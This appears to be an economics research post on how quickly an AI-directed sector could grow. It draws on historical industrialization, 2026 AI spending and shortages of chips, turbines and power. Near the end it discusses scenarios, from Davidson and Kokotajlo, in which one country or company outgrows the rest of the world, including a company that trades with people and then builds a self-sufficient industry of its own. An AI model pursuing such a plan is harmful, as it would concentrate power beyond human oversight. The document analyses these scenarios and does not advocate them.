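|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928–1940 | 5.1% | 14 years |
| China under Mao | 1952–1978 | 4.4% | 16 years |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 9.3% | 8 years |
| South Korea | 1962–1989 | over 8% | under 9 years |
| China after Mao | 1978–2003 | 7.9% | 9 years |

The more isolated economies grew at little more than half the speed of the trading ones. The Soviet rate is Maddison's.

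The gap overstates how much isolation slowed Soviet growth, because the 1930s were a bad decade almost everywhere. On Maddison's figures, Japan's output grew by only about 4.5% a year between 1928 and 1940, slightly less than the Soviet Union's, although Japan traded far more. Over 1928 to 1970, which includes the war and recovery in both countries, output per head grew by about 3.8% a year in Japan and 3.4% in the Soviet Union. Comparisons like this lead Allen to rank the Soviet Union just behind Japan among the developing economies of the twentieth century.

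China offers a comparison within one country, and its growth was 3.5 percentage points a year faster after 1978 than before. Trade doesn't account for all of the increase. Farming recovered in the early 1980s when families regained control of their land, which had little to do with exports. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2015), in *The Economy of People's Republic of China from 1953*, also link the later growth to more competition between firms and to reforms of prices and housing. Some of the 3.5 points surely came from foreign machines, methods and customers, but these figures don't show how much.

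Comparing only the successful open economies with the successful isolated ones would be misleading, because plenty of countries traded more than Maoist China and grew more slowly. The Soviet and Chinese records show that large countries could industrialize at 4 or 5% a year with limited trade and very bad government, which is faster than the world economy grew in most periods. They don't show how fast a better-run isolated economy would have grown.

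### Conditions that an AI-directed buildout would not share

Both countries could draw on surplus labour, in Lewis's sense, but the Soviet Union eventually ran out of it. Allen reports that the share of jobs unfilled on factories' main shift rose from 1% in 1960 to 12% in 1985. New machines stood idle because nobody was free to run them, and growth in output per head had stopped by 1985. Allen cites Weitzman's estimate that Soviet industry was unusually bad at substituting machines for workers, but he blames poor investment decisions more than technology. Robots able to run the machines would remove the labour shortage.

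Both countries could also copy methods that already worked elsewhere, which a buildout at the technological frontier could not do. The Soviet Union didn't have to invent the tractor or the assembly line, and it kept learning about foreign designs even when it had almost stopped buying foreign goods.

Both governments also kept consumption low by force. Soviet consumption per head still rose by about a quarter between 1928 and the late 1930s, on Allen's estimate. But wages fell in most urban jobs, and the gains went mainly to people who had moved from villages to cities. An elected government, or even one that feared unrest, would have had trouble restricting consumption this way to fund investment.

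Size also helped, because the Soviet Union had its own oil, coal and iron ore, as China largely did, while an isolated Korea would have had almost no oil. The world as a whole resembles the Soviet Union more than Korea in this respect, since it contains every country's resources. But as Soviet mines and oil fields in Europe ran down in the 1960s, planners had to spend enormous sums replacing them with new ones in Siberia. Allen thinks the country should have used less energy and imported more, but the world as a whole could only use less energy.

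## When an AI-directed sector stops being small

An AI-directed sector would start inside the human economy and could keep trading with it, as Korea did with the rest of the world. The Soviet Union, by contrast, stopped buying most foreign machines soon after it began to industrialize. The advantage of trade would shrink as the sector grew relative to the rest of the economy, and it would end much sooner for some inputs than for others.

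### From 1% of world output to half

Suppose the sector produces 1% of world output and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. To reach half of world output, the ratio of the sector's output to everyone else's has to rise 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1. If the sector grows at a yearly rate *g*, that takes

ln(99) ÷ ln((1 + *g*) ÷ 1.03) years.

The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the sector buys outside goods worth 40% of its output and sells outsiders the same amount.

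| Sector's share of world output | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if it doubles yearly | Its purchases as a share of outside output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 25 | 7 | 2.5 | 2% |
| 10% | 36 | 10 | 3.6 | 4% |
| 25% | 53 | 15 | 5.3 | 13% |
| 50% | 70 | 20 | 6.9 | 40% |

A sector growing at East Asian rates would have a large outside economy to trade with for longer than Korea's whole boom lasted. If it doubled every year instead, it would pass 10% of world output in under four years and reach half in about seven. At that pace, starting with 0.1% of world output would delay reaching half by only three and a half years.

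A sector that doubled every year, starting from the same share of world output as Japan or China, would gain as much share in 18 months as Japan did between 1950 and 1973, and as much in two years as China did between 1973 and 2003. Copper tripled in price after 2000 even though mining companies had a decade to respond to Chinese demand.

The sector also adds little to world growth while it is small. If it doubles every year and everything else grows by 3%, world output grows by only 4% in the first year. World growth reaches 10% when the sector makes up about 7% of the world economy, which is nearly Japan's share in 1973, and 30% when it makes up 28%. So while the sector could rely on a much larger outside economy, world growth would mostly look fairly ordinary.

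The sector's share of a particular input could be much larger than its share of output, as China's share of the world's metals was. If a sector with a share *s* of world output uses *k* times as much of some input per dollar of output as everyone else does, its share of that input is

*k* × *s* ÷ (*k* × *s* + 1 − *s*).

A sector with 1% of output and *k* = 20 takes 17% of the input. After its output doubles three times, it would take about 60%, if suppliers could deliver that much.

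### AI investment in 2026

Human managers choose the sites, sign the contracts and hire the builders for today's AI buildout, so AI systems do not yet plan this investment. Current spending is still the best available indication of what a young AI-directed sector would buy first.

Much of the money comes from Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. After their first-quarter results, the Financial Times put their planned capital spending for 2026 at about $725 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. World output is a little over $120 trillion a year at market exchange rates, and the world invests roughly a quarter of it. The four companies' plans come to about 0.6% of world output and 2.4% of world investment.

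Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in spending in the third quarter, and much of the rest went to things like warehouses. But the total leaves out every other company, including SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

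The four companies account for a much larger share of the growth in world investment than of the total. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). If world investment is growing by 5% a year, the quarterly total is some $370 billion higher than a year earlier, and these companies account for about 25% of the increase. Suppliers of machines and buildings have to meet that increase, so the buildout affects them far more than the companies' 2.4% share of total investment suggests.

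Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Bank of America estimates up to $1,163 billion for the largest data-centre companies, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Either figure would still be under 1% of world output.

The companies can no longer pay for all of this from their own profits. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion over the year to September, from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Together with Oracle, the four sold $218 billion of bonds in nine months, and Business Standard reports that Alphabet and Meta plan to raise another $180 billion by selling shares. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year, so investors can easily supply such sums, but it is less certain that they will, since the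 four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in a single day after reporting these results.

### Memory chips

Data centres account for a much larger share of demand in the markets for their inputs. The figures below use different measures because companies and analysts rarely report AI's share in the same way.

| Input | Share going to AI or to data centres | Price over the past year | When buyers can expect more |
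|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory (DRAM) | Nearly 20% of capacity for AI; over half of demand for all data centres | Up roughly 4.5-fold | Forecasts range from late 2027 to after 2030 |
| All chips | 36.5% of revenue | Memory up steeply | – |
| Large gas turbines | About 20% of one leading maker's customers | Up 10–20%, like for like | New orders for 2030 to 2032 |
| Transformers and grid equipment | Uncertain | Up by just under 10% at the same maker | Two to four years for large transformers in 2025 |
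| Electricity | About 1.5% of world use in 2024, all data centres | Varies by region | Varies by region |

DRAM is the working memory in phones, computers and servers. The first share in the table comes from TrendForce (2025), which expected AI to take nearly a fifth of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026. AI accelerators use stacked, high-speed DRAM, which takes up four times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The second share comes from Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) and covers ordinary servers as well as AI ones. The two are becoming harder to separate because AI agents also run a lot of work on ordinary servers.

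DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the amount of memory sold rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. If both figures cover the same period, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its earlier level. The contract price of one common chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

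Worldwide shipments of phones and computers each fell by about 20% over the year. If their makers' purchases of memory fell as much, it took a 4.5-fold price rise to cut those purchases by a fifth. If every buyer had responded the same way, demand at the old price would have needed to exceed the previous year's sales by only about 30% to push prices this high (1.04 ÷ 0.8 = 1.3). This estimate is rough, since phone makers can also put less memory in each phone. But it shows how a buyer with about a fifth of a market can multiply the price when factories are full and other customers have no good substitute.

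Competition for memory chips also makes the AI buildout more expensive. Memory makers sold about $220 billion of chips in 2025, and Gartner (2026) expects sales of $837 billion in 2026. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory in 2026, which would have cost an extra $44 billion at 2025 prices. On Gartner's forecast, buyers will pay an extra $617 billion, mostly because of higher prices and to a small extent because they are shifting towards more expensive types of memory. AI companies are bidding against one another as well as against phone makers, so part of their record spending buys no additional equipment.

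High prices are bringing new factories, but slowly. Micron expects the first wafers from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027. Root.cz reports in *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* that SK hynix, one of the two big Korean producers, has a $13 billion plant due to start in 2030. SK hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until then. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung, the other big Korean producer, expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 and last through 2028.

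Memory makers profit from such forecasts because worried customers sign contracts. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom TechRadar cites, points out that new supply has ended every previous memory boom, and he expects it to arrive in late 2027 or 2028. New supply also ended the copper and iron ore booms after 2011. Even so, a sector that doubled every year would grow two- to fourfold before the new memory plants opened.

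The contracts may speed up construction. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) reports that AI companies and cloud providers are signing three-to-five-year agreements, and that Samsung is putting 60–70% of its capacity into binding ones. Micron's customers have to pay whether or not they take the chips. These commitments remove some of the fear of overbuilding that has made chipmakers cautious. They also leave other buyers to compete for the remaining third or so, where prices could swing even more.

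Gartner puts AI data centres at 36.5% of all chip revenue in 2026 and more than 53% by 2030. Higher memory prices inflate the 2026 figure. But it covers every kind of chip, including cheap ones, so AI's share of the most advanced processors is probably higher. As with copper, a buyer that takes half the supply depends on new production for most of its further growth.

### Turbines, transformers and electricity

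Gas turbine makers have responded to the boom mainly by making customers wait longer. GE Vernova, one of the few companies that build the largest models, had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved in July and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). By December it was selling several slots for 2032. It expects to have at least 150 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2027 (MarketBeat, *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*) and plans to build 30 gigawatts a year by 2030, a rate at which those orders would take five years to fill.

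New contracts cost 10–20% more than at the end of 2025 on a comparable basis. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* reports that the average price per kilowatt rose by nearly 50%, though part of that increase may reflect changes in what customers order. Memory prices have risen much more. A 20% price rise understates the turbine shortage because the queue has stretched to six years, so a company that needs power in 2028 may be unable to buy a new turbine at the list price.

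Data-centre operators make up about 20% of GE Vernova's roughly 100 gas customers, but their share of the gigawatts could be quite different. One contract, for a SoftBank project in Ohio, covers nearly 8 gigawatts, or about 6% of the 130 gigawatts the company expected to have under contract at the end of 2026. The 20% also excludes utilities that buy turbines to supply data centres.

AI's share of demand is harder to judge for transformers because utilities buy most of them, partly to replace old equipment and connect solar and wind farms. GE Vernova expects prices for its grid equipment orders to rise by a high single-digit percentage in 2026. It took over the transformer maker Prolec in February and expects investment in Prolec's factories to raise output substantially in 2028.

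Electricity is the input of which AI still uses only a small share, at least worldwide. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. It expected them to account for less than a tenth of the growth in world demand up to 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States. The forecast predates the spending of 2026, so it may be too low.

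World averages mean little for electricity, because Norway can't send its surplus power to Ohio. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* reports that grids and power stations in some American regions are reaching their limits and that some places have halted construction of new data centres. Companies can respond by building where power is available, but relocating would not get them around a worldwide shortage of chips or turbines.

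An AI-directed sector that built factories and robots would use more steel, copper and machine tools per dollar than today's data centres do, and less memory. It might therefore have less trouble buying memory and more trouble buying machine tools. Like the data-centre buildout, it could stop being a small customer while its share of world output was still low. In 2026 that buildout was worth 0.6% of world output, less than half Korea's share in 1990, and was already too large for several of its suppliers to treat as a small customer.

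### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

The sector might also stop depending on outsiders by becoming larger than all of them. Davidson considers this possibility for a single country in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

He starts from the idea that AI could make growth speed up as an economy gets larger. More output pays for more AI systems and robots, which produce more output and better technology. In his simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so that

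*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y*₀ × *t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. Suppose one country begins with twice the output of another, and they grow at 6% and 3% a year at first. After ten years the larger country has 3.5 times the output of the smaller one, and the gap keeps widening. The result depends on technology improving faster in larger economies. In Erdil and Besiroglu's saving model, where technology never changes, two countries with the same saving rate grow equally fast whatever their size.

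Trade weakens the argument, as Davidson points out. Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if it tried to grow alone, other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI might take America past that threshold. Britain's share of world output grew about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable rise would take America to about 70%. (Multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives a share of 73%; the share itself can't grow eightfold from 25%.) America and its allies together already produce more than half.

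Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Essential steps in making semiconductors take place in many countries, and without trade, America would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson suggests that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third, which would still leave America ahead if it had started with more than half of world output. He thinks gradual decoupling is more plausible. America would replace foreign suppliers one at a time, so its output would never fall, though it would grow more slowly for a while. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the delay would seem a minor drawback.

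The assumption of equal losses is doubtful because a country that has to recreate ASML loses more than the country that already has it, so a bloc with 55% of world output could easily fall below half. Gradual decoupling is more convincing, and China's slow replacement of its foreign suppliers gives it some support.

Davidson takes a third objection most seriously. Countries behind the leader in AI could catch up by copying, as Japan and China did, unless the leader stopped its companies from selling their technology abroad.

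Davidson doubts that it would. An American company with abundant AI would have only a modest share of the world's factories, workers and raw materials, so it would earn the most by using its AI where those already are. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build robots with existing German machines. If several AI companies compete for the business, the German firms may keep most of the profit. The robots would then build more robots in Germany, and the German government could tax them. He expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States, even if America has a big lead in AI.

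In that scenario, the AI-directed sector would spread by converting the existing economy factory by factory. Its outside suppliers would mostly join it rather than fall behind. That makes losing them as outside suppliers less of a problem, because each converted factory brings its machines and trained staff. But conversion doesn't create new capacity, and the combined economy still has to make its own additional machines.

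### Growing by trading first

Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. It would need more than half of the world's physical capital, which he puts at about $400 trillion in total. No company could buy that much. But if a company acquired $1 trillion of capital, more than the four largest investors plan to spend in 2026, and used it to build more, nine doublings would turn it into $512 trillion. To do this within a nine-month lead over its rivals, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AI can do all human work. At that rate, nine doublings would take nine years, so he thought the company was unlikely to succeed. He later added that success looked more plausible if AI systems first made themselves much more capable.

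Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in an online discussion that such a company could grow at first by trading with the human economy. It would sell software, drugs, films and consulting, and spend the income on raw materials and human labour to build a new kind of industry that it kept for itself. Once that industry could expand without outside help, the company would no longer need customers, and the money it had earned would hardly matter.

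Korea used the same method much more slowly, selling cloth to buy looms rather than films to buy minerals. Kokotajlo also doubts that other countries could catch up by copying. People take months or years to work out how a foreign product was made, and if the leader is advancing a hundred times faster than normal, whatever they learn will already be out of date. Davidson answered that the followers would also have AI and could use it to copy faster. Who is right depends largely on how good the followers' AI would be, and Davidson accepted that a follower using AI six months behind the leader's might be too slow.

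They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson argued that the company would need the cooperation of firms like ASML and TSMC, which could demand a large share of the gains or wait six months and deal with a rival. Kokotajlo thought the company could buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers enough to work with it instead, and have its own machines in less than six months. Davidson thought this would take longer, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Kokotajlo himself put the chance of the fastest version, in which superintelligent AI builds radically new technology within three months, between 5% and 50%.

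The memory market supports Davidson on this point. A few firms control about 90% of the supply, and some of the richest companies in history have been offering them several times the old price. The buyers have secured a larger share of existing output and, at best, persuaded the suppliers to start building plants that will open between 2027 and 2030. Kokotajlo's company would face the same wait if it relied on money, so it would have to be far better than today's firms at building plants quickly.
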